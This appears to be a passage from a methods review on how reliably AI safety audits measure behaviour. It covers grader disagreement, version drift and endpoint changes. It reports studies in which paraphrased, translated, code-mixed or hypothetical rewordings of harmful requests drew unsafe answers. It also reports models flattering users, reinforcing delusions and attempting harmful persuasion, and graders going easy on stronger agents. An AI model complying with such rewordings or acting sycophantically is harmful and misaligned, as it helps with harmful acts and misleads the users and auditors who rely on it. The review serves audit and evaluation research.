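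Checks of how human a simulated user seems can also miss bias. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) told a simulated user to favor one agent by excusing its errors and accepting imperfect work. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of the quality measures adapted from three earlier studies detected the bias. An auditor that was lenient toward its own model could also pass these checks.

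### Paraphrased probes

Experiments on wording usually send single messages so that the researcher can control every word. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used four variants of each of 370 harmful requests: a paraphrase made by translating the request into another language and back, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. Five older models answered every version at temperature zero, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether each answer gave useful help with the harmful act.

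| Model | Unsafe answers, original wording | Average over all five forms | Lowest and highest form | Unsafe under at least one form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6% | 8.8% | 7.3% to 13.5% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 5.8% | 4.3% to 7.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 13.9% | 10.8% to 15.1% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 10.2% | 6.5% to 14.9% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 15.7% | 6.8% to 20.0% | 25.1% |

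The paraphrase alone changed the overall rates by 0.3 to 5.1 points, but individual requests were less stable. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of the 370 requests got a safe answer in the original wording but an unsafe one in at least one of the other forms. Repeating the original wording five times produced no new unsafe answers for the two models tested, so rerunning a single wording would not have found these failures.

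Zhou and colleagues conclude that the original wording gives too optimistic a picture. This is true of whether any form of a request can get harmful help, but the share of requests that are unsafe under at least one form cannot fall as forms are added. The original wording overstated the average unsafe rate for three of the five models, so the data can support a warning about worst cases without showing that a reported average is too low.

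Temperature zero may also exaggerate the effect of wording, because it makes outcomes all-or-nothing. A paraphrase that raises the probability of a harmful answer from 45% to 55% at the usual temperature could, at temperature zero, switch the model from never giving that answer to always giving it.

Several other experiments compare paraphrasing with larger changes. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tests for sycophancy in models that process images and text, using several kinds of pressure, such as a plain statement of the wrong answer or an appeal to authority. The researchers wrote three further paraphrases of each kind. On the log-odds scale, the spread between kinds of pressure was 2.1 times the spread between paraphrases of the same kind. If both spreads are standard deviations, the variance between kinds is about 4.4 times the variance between paraphrases. The two strongest kinds stayed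 clearly apart, but variation between paraphrases left the order of the weaker kinds partly unresolved.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) studies choices such as whether to rescue an unframed watercolor or a healthy dog in a waterproof coat from the rain. A model rewrote the prompts, and 262 rewrites passed screening. The researchers inspected 50 of them for changes in meaning and sampled four answers to each accepted rewrite. They found the results robust to these rewrites but caution that other rewordings could have an effect.

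The closest multi-turn experiment changes the target's instructions rather than the user's messages. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote a long system prompt that asks the target to put accuracy first, and also tried two shorter accuracy prompts, with 100 scenarios for each behavior. All three prompts reduced sycophancy in all four targets, but by different amounts. GPT-5.6 Sol's sycophancy rate fell from 56% to 10% with the long prompt, 31% with a three-sentence prompt and 25% with a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth. Rerun noise of about 4 points is too small to explain these differences, but the prompts differ in more than wording, because the shorter ones also ask for brief replies and drop the friendly persona in the original instructions.

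None of these experiments rephrases the scenario of an adaptive multi-turn audit while keeping its meaning constant. Doing so would take repeated rollouts of every wording. In the invented audit from the theory section, wording adds 0.30 to the variance of one model's scores, while the course of the conversation and the grading together add 1.60. If each of two wordings had one rollout, the difference between their scores would have a standard deviation of 1.9 points, compared with 1.8 if wording had no effect, so one can learn almost nothing about wording from a single pair of transcripts.

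### When a new wording is a new test

A change of wording is noise if the audit's conclusion is supposed to hold for either version. The audit can then average over the versions and count the variation between them as error. In the café audit, adding "my accountant has already approved it" to a neutral request introduces pressure from an authority. A model might resist ordinary enthusiasm but still defer to an accountant, so averaging the two results would hide a difference that the audit may be meant to find. The audit should instead treat the kind of pressure as a fixed facet and report each kind separately.

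Sycophancy benchmarks often make untested choices about how the user pushes back. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out that each benchmark makes its own choice of how many turns to run, what the user's objection says, and whether the user names an alternative answer. It also cites evidence that phrasing the same input as a question rather than an assertion substantially changes measured sycophancy. Two benchmarks can therefore disagree because they apply different kinds of pressure, even if each gives stable results when its own prompts are paraphrased.

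Researchers need to decide which wordings are equivalent before they see the target's scores, because the size of a score difference doesn't show whether the meaning changed. If they discarded every paraphrase that changed the score as non-equivalent, their estimate of wording variance would be close to zero, however sensitive the target was to wording.

An audit that rewords its probes can check whether each rewording kept the original meaning, separately from scoring the response. In the experiment with harmful requests, Zhou and colleagues had the grader judge whether each variant kept the original intent. It accepted 92% to 94% of the paraphrases, translations and mixed-language versions, but only 82% of the indirect questions, some of which had turned a request for help into an abstract question. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest rate of unsafe answers to the original wording but the second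 lowest to indirect questions, and part of that apparent improvement may have occurred because the indirect questions were easier to answer safely. Excluding variants that changed the intent had little effect on the share of requests that got an unsafe answer in at least one form. That share fell from 27.8% to 25.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and stayed the same for the other two models reported. The same grader judged both intent and safety, so an independent check would be stronger.

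*Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the target itself to check whether rewording preserves a request's intent. The target receives each reworded request twice, once to identify what the user wants and once to respond. If it identifies the same intent in two versions but refuses only one, its behavior depends on the wording. If it no longer understands the second version, the change in its response is weak evidence about its willingness to help.

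The target in an adaptive audit never sees the scenario text, so checking that text isn't enough to establish that two audits ran the same test. The reward-hacking scenario in *Audit tools of the trade* was word for word the same with and without the transcripts, but an auditor that had read the abstract could set the target an impossible task instead of a difficult one. The scores may therefore describe different situations. Conversely, two differently worded scenarios can lead an auditor to run the same test. To tell whether the tests were the same, someone has to compare what reached the target: whether the task was possible, what the user asked for, and how hard the user pressed.

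## Experiments that change the grader

Rescoring saved transcripts isolates the variation due to the grader. Pulipaka and colleagues could not separate this variation from changes in the target's behavior in their sycophancy reruns.

### Four parts of grader variation

Some graders are harsher than others overall, and graders also differ on particular transcripts. A single grader may score the same transcript differently a second time, and its standards can change when the provider updates the model. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured all four effects by having twelve grader models score 977 Brazilian practice-exam essays three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Essays are simpler to grade than conversations, but an audit could use the same design.

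| Part | Size in the essay study | What reduces its effect on an average score |
|---|---|---|
| Overall severity | 16.7% of the variance | More graders only |
| Disagreement about particular texts | 14.3% | More transcripts or more graders |
| Inconsistency on regrading | 7.8% | More transcripts, more graders or repeated grading |
| Change of grader version | Average shifts of 19 to 133 points | Neither more transcripts nor more graders |

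Most of the remaining variance came from differences between the essays. The severity component has a standard deviation of 64 points, so if one grader scores 100 essays, its severity adds an error of about 64 points to the average. Disagreement and inconsistency together add about 7 points. Scoring 1,000 essays would reduce that smaller error to about 2 points but would not change the error from severity. Using five graders would reduce the severity error to about 28 points.

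Correlations don't show how much graders differ in harshness, because they ignore constant offsets. All twelve graders' scores had correlations with human scores between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the harshest and most lenient graders were 219 points apart on average. In Messing's safety experiment, however, disagreement about particular responses was the largest component of the variance, at 43.9%.

Such disagreement averages out over transcripts only if the grader has no consistent bias for or against a target's style. Adding graders is also a poor defense against version changes, because it reduces the effect of a change in any one grader but adds more models that can change.

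### Grading the same transcript again

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open-weight models each grade the same material three times with identical prompts and settings. In one task, the grader decided whether a summary was consistent with an article. In the other, it read two multi-turn conversations and chose the better one or declared a tie. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

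| Grader | Summaries | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Even Qwen3 gave the same verdict all three times for only 61.3% of the conversation pairs. On the summaries, a majority vote over the three runs raised accuracy against human labels by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude that turning off sampling makes graders less accurate, but accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.7 points, which is no more than the standard deviation between runs.

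A more recent test found much better consistency. Rupawalla (2026), in *Bank-World*, tested models on simulated banking work and had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 64 saved attempts twice. It gave the same verdict on 346 of 353 criteria, or 98.0%. The overall score changed for two attempts, both multi-turn, and in each case one grading gave a full pass and the other did not. The improvement could be due to using a newer grader than those in *Rating Roulette*, or to using criteria more specific than an overall preference between conversations. The 64 attempts came from the first few tasks on a list, so they may not be typical.

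Rupawalla also compared two graders, GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus, which disagreed on 3.6% of the multi-turn criteria. In a small sample, Opus disagreed with its own earlier verdict on 2.9% of criteria. If that rate holds in a larger sample, much of the disagreement between the two graders may come from inconsistency rather than different standards. The choice of grader changed which target came first in the multi-turn tasks. Opus scored 0.538 and Gemini 0.510 when Sol graded, compared with 0.566 and 0.571 when Opus graded. The gaps between targets were within statistical error. A single verdict can change the ranking because failing a mandatory criterion reduces the whole score to zero.

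A grader can also give the same verdict for different reasons each time. In *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026), graders checked whether workplace documents followed instructions, and their verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time across reruns. But when the instruction was a word limit, the most common justification appeared in as few as 19% of runs, because the graders reported different word counts from run to run. An audit that uses a grader's explanation as evidence for a finding has to check the explanation as well as the score.

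Tiny changes to the grading prompt can also affect the grades. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) introduced typos, line breaks and synonyms into the prompt. On a dialogue benchmark, only 2 of 35 combinations of grader and criterion met the paper's thresholds for both consistency across these edits and overall reliability.

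### Why percentage agreement misleads

When nearly all transcripts pass, two graders will agree on most of them even if they never flag the same one. If each grader flags 5 of 100 transcripts at random, both pass a given transcript with probability 0.95 × 0.95 and both flag it with probability 0.05 × 0.05, so they agree 90.5% of the time by chance. Haldar and Hockenmaier use the same figures to show that 90% agreement can be worse than chance.

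Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The table applies it and an alternative, Gwet's AC1, to the two graders in the example. Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement differently.

| Transcripts that both graders flag | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | −0.05 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 94% | 0.37 | 0.93 |
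| 4 | 98% | 0.79 | 0.98 |

Kappa also depends on the failure rate, so values from audits with different failure rates aren't comparable. The same 98% agreement would give a kappa of 0.96 if half the transcripts were failures. If neither grader flags anything, kappa is undefined. Shergadwala prefers AC1 for these reasons. But AC1 can be 0.89 for two graders who have no flagged transcript in common, which makes it a poor choice for audits of rare behavior. Publishing the four counts behind any coefficient is more informative. These are the numbers of transcripts that both graders flagged, only the first flagged, only the second flagged, and neither flagged.

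### Rotating graders across transcripts

The cheapest way to deal with severity is to share the transcripts out among several graders. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, work out when this is better than having every grader score everything. For a single target, they split each score into

X = μ + scenario + rollout + grader + residual

The residual combines graders' disagreements about particular transcripts with each grader's own inconsistency. Zhu and colleagues estimated the variance components on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations with fixed user messages. Three targets each produced ten rollouts per scenario, and five graders scored every rollout from 1 to 10. Unlike the factorial experiments described earlier, this design has several graders score each of a target's repeated answers.

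| Component | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | 1.530 | 0.882 | 0.634 |
| Rollout | 0.266 | 0.238 | 0.076 |
| Grader | 0.947 | 0.503 | 0.339 |
| Residual | 1.486 | 1.130 | 0.564 |

Rollouts account for 5% to 9% of the variance in each target's scores, and severity accounts for 18% to 22%. The second user message here is the same whatever the target replies, so the rollout share would probably be larger with an adaptive auditor.

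With n scenarios, m rollouts of each, and K graders from a panel of P who score every rollout, the variance of the average is

σ²(scenario)/n + σ²(rollout)/(nm) + σ²(residual)/(nmK) + [σ²(grader)/K] × (P − K)/(P − 1)

The last term doesn't depend on n or m. For Qwen, with 80 scenarios, one rollout each and one grader picked at random, the four terms are 0.019, 0.003, 0.019 and 0.947. The standard error is 0.99 points, nearly all of it from the choice of grader.

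If the five graders take turns instead, each scores 16 of the 80 conversations. Each grader's bias then counts equally in the average, and because Zhu and colleagues define bias relative to the panel's average, the biases add up to zero. This removes the last term and lowers the standard error to 0.20, still with 80 grading calls.

Having all five graders score every rollout also cancels the bias, but it takes five calls per rollout. With 400 calls, it covers one rollout of each scenario, while rotation covers five. Excluding the scenario term, which is the same for both, the variance for Qwen is 0.0070 with all five graders on every rollout and 0.0044 with rotation. Assigning a random grader to each of the 400 rollouts gives 0.0067, because some graders happen to get more rollouts than others.

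The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The panel average is the right standard. If all five graders are a point too generous, so is the rotated score. Three of the five were also targets, and Qwen ranked itself first while the panel as a whole ranked it last, so some self-preference remains in the average.
- The order of the scenarios is unrelated to the rotation. If every fifth scenario tests sycophancy, one grader gets all of them. Rotating separately within each behavior avoids this, and using the same assignment for every target keeps comparisons fair.
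- Graders' reactions to particular scenarios behave like independent noise. With five rollouts per scenario this hardly matters, because each scenario meets every grader once. With one rollout, the reactions add noise that shrinks only as scenarios are added.
- All graders cost the same. Otherwise rotation costs the average price of a panel member, which may be more than the price of the cheapest grader.

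Zhu and colleagues checked the formulas by drawing 5,000 subsamples from their data at each budget. With five calls per scenario, rotation had 30% to 35% less variance than random assignment, close to what the formulas predicted. But they calculated those predictions from the same pool of scores, so the match confirms the algebra without testing whether the panel average is correct.

Rotating graders also corrects only average scores. A single transcript's score still carries its grader's bias, so an audit that reports individual findings needs a second grader to score the transcripts behind them. Estimating how much the graders disagree requires all of them to score a small shared subset of transcripts.

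### When the grader model changes

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested the common belief that newer graders are harsher. They had successive versions of three open-weight models score the same machine-learning research proposals using the same prompt. The table shows the results for the main pool of proposals, with shifts expressed in standard deviations of the scores.

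| Update | Change in average | Share of the top 30% replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (not significant) | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |

The more serious changes don't show up in the averages. The new Gemma was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on weak proposals but 0.43 more lenient on strong ones, so its average hardly changed. The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a rationale specific to each one.

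An anchor set reveals such changes. It is a fixed collection of saved items that both versions score, so any difference comes from the grader. Zhang and Yang used 48 anchors, some clean, some flawed and some ordinary, and needed about 200 grading calls. They check for three problems in order:

1. If more than half the scores fall on one value, or the grader barely separates clean items from flawed ones, the new version is unusable for this task.
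2. If the two versions order the items less similarly than either version does when it scores them twice, the audit should keep the old grader or regrade everything with the new one.
3. If the order holds but more than 10% of items cross the pass mark, a correction estimated from the anchors may be enough.

The second check needs the repeat scoring because a grader's inconsistency alone reorders items. Kendall's τ is 1 for identical orderings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was between 0.68 and 0.82 when the Qwen and Gemma graders rescored the same items with no change of version. Between versions, it was 0.61 for Qwen and 0.51 for Gemma. By this test, Qwen's ordering changed as well as Gemma's, although Zhang and Yang describe Qwen's update as mainly a shift in the average.

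Few anchors are needed to detect a large shift, because each item is compared with itself, so differences in quality between items cancel out. In Sunkavalli's essay study, 20 anchors would usually have been enough to detect four of the five version changes, including a drop of 133 points between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, required about 100 anchors.

Anchors can still mislead if they differ from the material in the audit. The Gemma update looked 0.30 standard deviations stricter on the anchors but only 0.11 on the main pool. An update from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 moved 12.5% of the anchors across the pass mark, but 33% of the pool. Mistral's scores bunched together on proposals but not on code reviews. Anchors should therefore be the same kind of transcript as those in the audit and include borderline cases. The old grader also has to score them before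 its provider withdraws it, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4 partway through Sunkavalli's study.

### When graders agree and are wrong

Rotation and anchor sets compare graders only with one another, so neither can detect a bias that all of them share. In the essay study, for example, eleven of the twelve graders were harsher than the human reference, and the average of all twelve was 88 points below it. Rotating the graders would remove the differences between them but not the 88-point gap. That reference came from essay-correction websites, but Sunkavalli found the same pattern on English essays that two trained raters had scored. All eleven graders in that test were harsher than the raters on all four sets of essays, by about 19% of the score range on average, while the two raters differed from each other by about 1%.

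Graders also make the same mistakes on the same items. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labeled. If k graders' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel carries as much information about the average error rate as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent graders. The correlation was 0.39, so nine graders were worth 2.2. They were unanimous on 319 items, and the human majority disagreed with 29 of those verdicts.

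Stronger models also make correlated errors when grading. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an error correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, so the three together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent graders. Each was more accurate than the open-weight models in the study, but their remaining errors overlapped more. An analysis that treats every grader's vote as independent therefore overstates its certainty. In one test with ten graders and 100 items, 28% of resampled comparisons were significant only when the analysis treated the votes as independent.

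Some of this correlation may come from errors in the reference labels. Suppose two graders are each right 95% of the time and err independently, but 4% of the human labels are wrong. On the mislabeled items, both graders usually give the correct answer and are marked wrong. Their measured errors then have a correlation of 0.40, even though the graders share no bias. The effect is strongest for accurate graders because they make few real errors. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of labels hardly changed the correlation among ten open-weight graders, but those graders were right only about 63% of the time.

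*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) provides the most direct evidence about sycophancy. It compared a grader's labels with the majority label of human annotators on 299 examples. Kappa was 0.84, which usually indicates excellent agreement. But in all 24 disagreements, the grader flagged inappropriate agreement and the human majority did not. As a result, the grader flagged 52% of the examples, compared with 44% for the human majority.

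The gap could be larger for rare behavior. The grader wrongly flagged 14% of the examples that people considered acceptable. If that held in an audit where the true rate was 5%, the grader would report about 19% even if it caught every real case. Human labels on a random sample of both flagged and unflagged transcripts would reveal this overcount. Checking only the flagged ones would miss any failures the grader had passed.

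Human labels are also uncertain. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), three independent annotators agreed on 86.1% of verdicts, with an alpha of only 0.67. The annotators in *From Preference Data to Personalization* discussed conflicting cases before settling their labels, so their final agreement doesn't show how often they would have disagreed without discussion. When annotators split almost evenly and the majority label is treated as correct, a grader that gives the minority label is marked wrong on what is a matter of opinion.

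Human raters agree less when the scale is finer. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.78 between a sycophancy grader and the human consensus on 73 responses. The human raters, who were not independent of the study's author, had an average kappa of 0.58 with one another on whether a response was sycophantic, but only 0.21 on its score from 1 to 5. Labels like these can help check a grader's pass/fail verdicts, but not whether its scores are half a point too harsh.

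## Comparisons across model versions and over time

In an audit that compares releases, model version is the object of measurement. If someone cites a finding about one version as evidence about a product that has since changed, version becomes a facet, and the difference between releases becomes measurement error.

In the invented audit from the theory section, one model's average score had an absolute error variance of 0.415, and the true scores of successive versions had a variance of 0.15. The difference between two versions' true scores therefore has a variance of 2 × 0.15 = 0.30. Using the old version's score for the new one raises the error variance from 0.415 to 0.715, and the standard error from 0.64 to 0.85 points. More scenarios, rollouts and graders would reduce the 0.415 but not the 0.30.

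A model's name often doesn't identify its exact version. Zhang and colleagues compared four models built on the same Llama base with different further training. With the same conversation partner, the models hedged in 20% to 40% of their replies. Results can also depend on how the model is accessed. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 14 scenarios in which a simulated user drifted into manic or conspiratorial thinking over 20 turns. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the API as on the ChatGPT website, although OpenAI offers that API model for studying how ChatGPT behaves.

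### Repeated queries to the same endpoint

An endpoint is the address and model name to which software sends its requests. Interest in how endpoints change goes back to *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which found that GPT-4's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between its March and June versions. Those versions were publicly identified as different, whereas more recent studies query the same model name repeatedly.

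Kirgis and colleagues provide the only multi-turn example. In October 2025 they ran scenarios from the Spiral-Bench benchmark through the API and compared the results with Spiral-Bench's own conversations from August, which used the same GPT-5 endpoint. GPT-5 also graded both sets. In August the target showed about ten times as much negative behavior, such as reinforcing delusions, as positive behavior, such as suggesting help. In October the ratio was similarly large in the other direction, though human graders put it at only 2.6 to 1. GPT-4o's results hardly changed between the two months, so a general change in the test setup is a less likely explanation. The GPT-5 endpoint's name ended in "latest", and according to OpenAI's documentation it points to whatever snapshot ChatGPT currently uses. The reversal therefore shows how much results can change when the snapshot behind an endpoint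 can change, but it isn't evidence that they would change this much with a fixed snapshot.

Smaller changes are hard to tell from ordinary rerun variation. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) sent 100 identical ranking requests to a hosted grader 24 hours apart and got exactly the same ranking only 78 times. The researchers first called this "overnight drift", then repeated the requests five times within each of two days. Median agreement was 0.805 within a day and 0.800 between days, so the overnight gap had no detectable effect.

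A same-day baseline can also reveal real drift. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) had several models score the same items twice a day in the weeks before the November 2026 midterm elections. For every model, scores from consecutive days differed more than scores from the same day did, by an extra 0.08 to 0.20 points for presidential actions. For four of the model configurations, scores 25 days apart differed by 0.46 to 0.62 points, less than the 0.67 to 0.88 points by which they differed from other models' scores on the same day. Drift of this size would rarely make one model look like another, but it could matter in a comparison of two similar releases.

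### Testing whether an endpoint still serves the same model

An auditor can also test whether a model has changed without measuring the behavior of interest. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) formalizes this as a test of whether a reference model and an endpoint have the same distribution of responses, using samples from both on the same prompts. An auditor who can run a local copy of the model can use it as the reference. For example, *DiFR* (2025) describes a test that checks how highly the local copy ranks the tokens the endpoint returned. For a closed model, the reference has to be the endpoint's own earlier output, as in *You've Changed* (2025), which compares text collected at different times.

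Two studies use only the first token of each response, because comparing whole responses is expensive. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour and recorded the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens. These fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the test compares their averages over two adjacent windows of 24 requests. Over more than four months, it flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 of 189 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, a six-week audit would have about a 9% chance of spanning a change. The rate varied widely by provider, from 2.2 a year at Fireworks to none on 19 OpenAI endpoints.

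Most endpoints don't return log probabilities, so Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts on which a model at temperature zero alternates between two first tokens. They use these prompts to detect changes, because even a slight change to the model usually makes it choose the same token every time. They checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed that the provider had made one of these changes by redirecting requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion.

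Most of the other suspected changes remain unconfirmed. When the first team asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details. The tests also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. Since they can detect a single step of further training, many of the changes they find may have no effect on sycophancy or deception. They can also miss a change that doesn't affect the first token, such as a setting that shortens answers. A detected change is therefore a reason to rerun part of the audit, but auditors can be only moderately confident that nothing has changed when the tests find no difference.

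A dated model name helps keep the system constant but doesn't guarantee it. *The Dice Roll Method* points out that a provider can change the numerical precision, safety filters or routing behind a fixed snapshot. Some faults affect only a fraction of requests. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went unnoticed for weeks.

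### When grading errors differ between versions

Even if both versions stay constant, the grader may treat them differently. Kaplan (2026) argues in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that an imperfect grader can still detect a change, as long as its biases are the same before and after.

Suppose a grader flags sycophancy in a share h of the transcripts that contain it (the hit rate) and a share f of those that don't (the false-alarm rate). If the true rate is p, the audit reports

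hp + f(1 − p)

In this invented example, sycophancy becomes more common in the new version:

| | True rate | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 20% | 90% | 10% | 26% |
| New version, same grading errors | 25% | 90% | 10% | 30% |
| New version, subtler flattery | 25% | 60% | 5% | 19% |

When the grader's error rates are the same for both versions, the true increase of 5 points appears as 4. Constant error rates shrink a difference but don't reverse it, as long as the hit rate exceeds the false-alarm rate. In the last row, the new version flatters in a way that the grader often misses, so the audit shows an improvement of 7 points.

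*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested how often this condition fails by comparing fixed graders' verdicts with reference outcomes in three datasets. Only the first contains successive versions. The other two compare different agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with tools.

| Data | Reference outcome | Graders | Comparisons with detectable agent-dependent error |
|---|---|---|---|
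| SWE-bench Verified: 35 coding agents, 250 software issues | Automated tests | 3 | 32 of 60 |
| τ-bench: 2 customer service agents, 155 tasks | Final state of a database | 4 | 6 of 8 |
| AgentRewardBench: 4 web agents, 1,106 attempts | Expert labels | 15 | 10 of 90 |

The 60 coding comparisons come from 20 pairs of versions, each judged by three graders. In simulations where a grader's errors depended only on the task and its outcome, about 1% of comparisons met the same criterion. One update to a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent lowered the share of issues solved by 0.4 points according to the tests, but raised it by 8.0 and 9.6 points according to two of the graders.

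The effect on decisions was smaller than these counts suggest. In eight of the 60 comparisons, the grader indicated an upgrade that the tests did not establish, and in three it missed one that the tests did establish. In the simulations, graders with constant errors disagreed with the tests even more often, because constant errors obscure real differences.

The clearest reversal was in τ-bench's retail tasks, where GPT-4o succeeded 9.0 points less often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to the database check but was rated 17.8 points better by GPT-6 Sol. The written policy prohibited agents from calling a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, and GPT-4o did so much less often. The database check ignores the rule, but the grader's instructions asked whether the agent had followed the policy. GPT-6 Sol was therefore partly measuring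 policy compliance, and the reversal reflects different definitions of success rather than grading error.

The graders were more likely to accept failed work from more capable coding agents. The rank correlation between an agent's success rate and this leniency averaged 0.82, and it was 0.94 in a follow-up with eight other agents. Faulty tests could explain part of this if they wrongly failed strong agents more often. A separate model disputed the tests' verdicts in 23% of a sample of failures that most graders had accepted, but no more often for stronger agents. These results concern only success at tasks, and whether graders are also more lenient toward sycophancy or deception by more capable models remains untested.

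Two common safeguards don't solve the problem. The anchor sets described in the previous section show whether the grader has changed, but their transcripts are fixed, so they can't reveal errors that only a new version's style causes. The other safeguard is to correct the new score using the grader's error rates on the old version. In the example, this gives (0.19 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or about 11%, when the true rate is 25%, and the error in the comparison grows from 12 points to 14. In Li's coding data, this correction made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse and raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

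### Running the versions side by side

A design that separates a real change from drift needs the old version to run again alongside the new one. Suppose an audit gave the old version a sycophancy score of 3.0 in January, and the new version scores 3.9 in June. Three further steps show what the difference of 0.9 contains:

1. Run the old version again in June. If it now scores 3.6, the difference between versions under the same conditions is 0.3, and the other 0.6 arose while the version's name stayed the same.
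2. Have the June grader rescore the January transcripts. If their average rises from 3.0 to 3.5, a change in grading accounts for 0.5 of that 0.6.
3. Attribute the remaining 0.1 to the old endpoint, the auditor or chance. An identity test on the endpoint can help narrow this down.

Each of these averages also has its own sampling error, so the remaining difference of 0.3 between the versions could still be chance.

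The June runs should use dated snapshots of both versions, test them with the same scenarios and auditor, and mix runs of the two versions in random order over the same days. A change in the auditor or grader then affects both versions about equally. Random order also limits the damage from an outage. Li lost access to one of his four graders after 7,653 of 8,750 coding verdicts, but he had randomized the order, so the missing verdicts weren't concentrated in the agents he would otherwise have tested last.

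Kaplan adds a null test, which compares two independent samples from an unchanged model. The difference should be close to zero, and its spread shows how large a difference between versions must be to distinguish it from chance variation. His experiments also show why the record should include settings. He trained a small reasoning model on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice until more than three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its behavior worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. Comparing two releases in only one mode could therefore miss a change that appears in the other. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, likewise treats the model version, request format and request date as part of the system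 being measured.

Blinded grading means removing model names and dates from the transcripts and shuffling the two versions together. This prevents a grader from favoring a transcript because it carries the newer label. Graders can still react to style, and Li's coding graders made version-dependent errors without seeing any agent's name. People have to label a random sample of scenarios for both versions, without knowing which is which, to correct for those errors. Automated verdicts reduce this work only slightly. In Li's simulations with 80 coding tasks whose outcomes were known, adding automated verdicts to the human labels narrowed the interval for the difference between versions by about 5%.

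### After a provider withdraws a version

After a model version becomes unavailable, new graders and people can still score its saved transcripts, but no one can produce new rollouts. If the original audit ran each scenario once, the version's rollout variance will stay unknown, and so will the effect of using a different auditor or wording. Researchers also can't reproduce a suspicious finding or run the old version side by side with another.

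Auditors also have to reuse old scenarios to compare new results with earlier ones. During the work on *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), a study of whether models attempt harmful persuasion, Google's Gemini endpoints changed twice and earlier versions became unavailable. The study therefore compared three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro on an older set of topics, the only set with results from the earlier versions. The newest version attempted persuasion about 50 percentage points less often on some of the most harmful topics, a difference far too large for rerun noise to be a likely cause. A difference of a few points would have been much harder to interpret without rerunning the old versions.

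Open weights make comparisons over time easier because anyone can keep a copy of the model, but the copy doesn't include the provider's system prompt, filters or serving software. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on endpoints serving open-weight models.

For closed models, a partial remedy is to test each new version alongside its predecessor while both are available, and to add up the differences. The total becomes less certain with each comparison added. If each comparison uses fresh runs and has a standard error of 0.28 points, the total across three has a standard error of 0.49 points. A bias that recurs in every comparison, such as a grader's growing leniency toward newer models, accumulates faster because it doesn't partly cancel as random errors do.

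## Calculations of how many runs an audit needs

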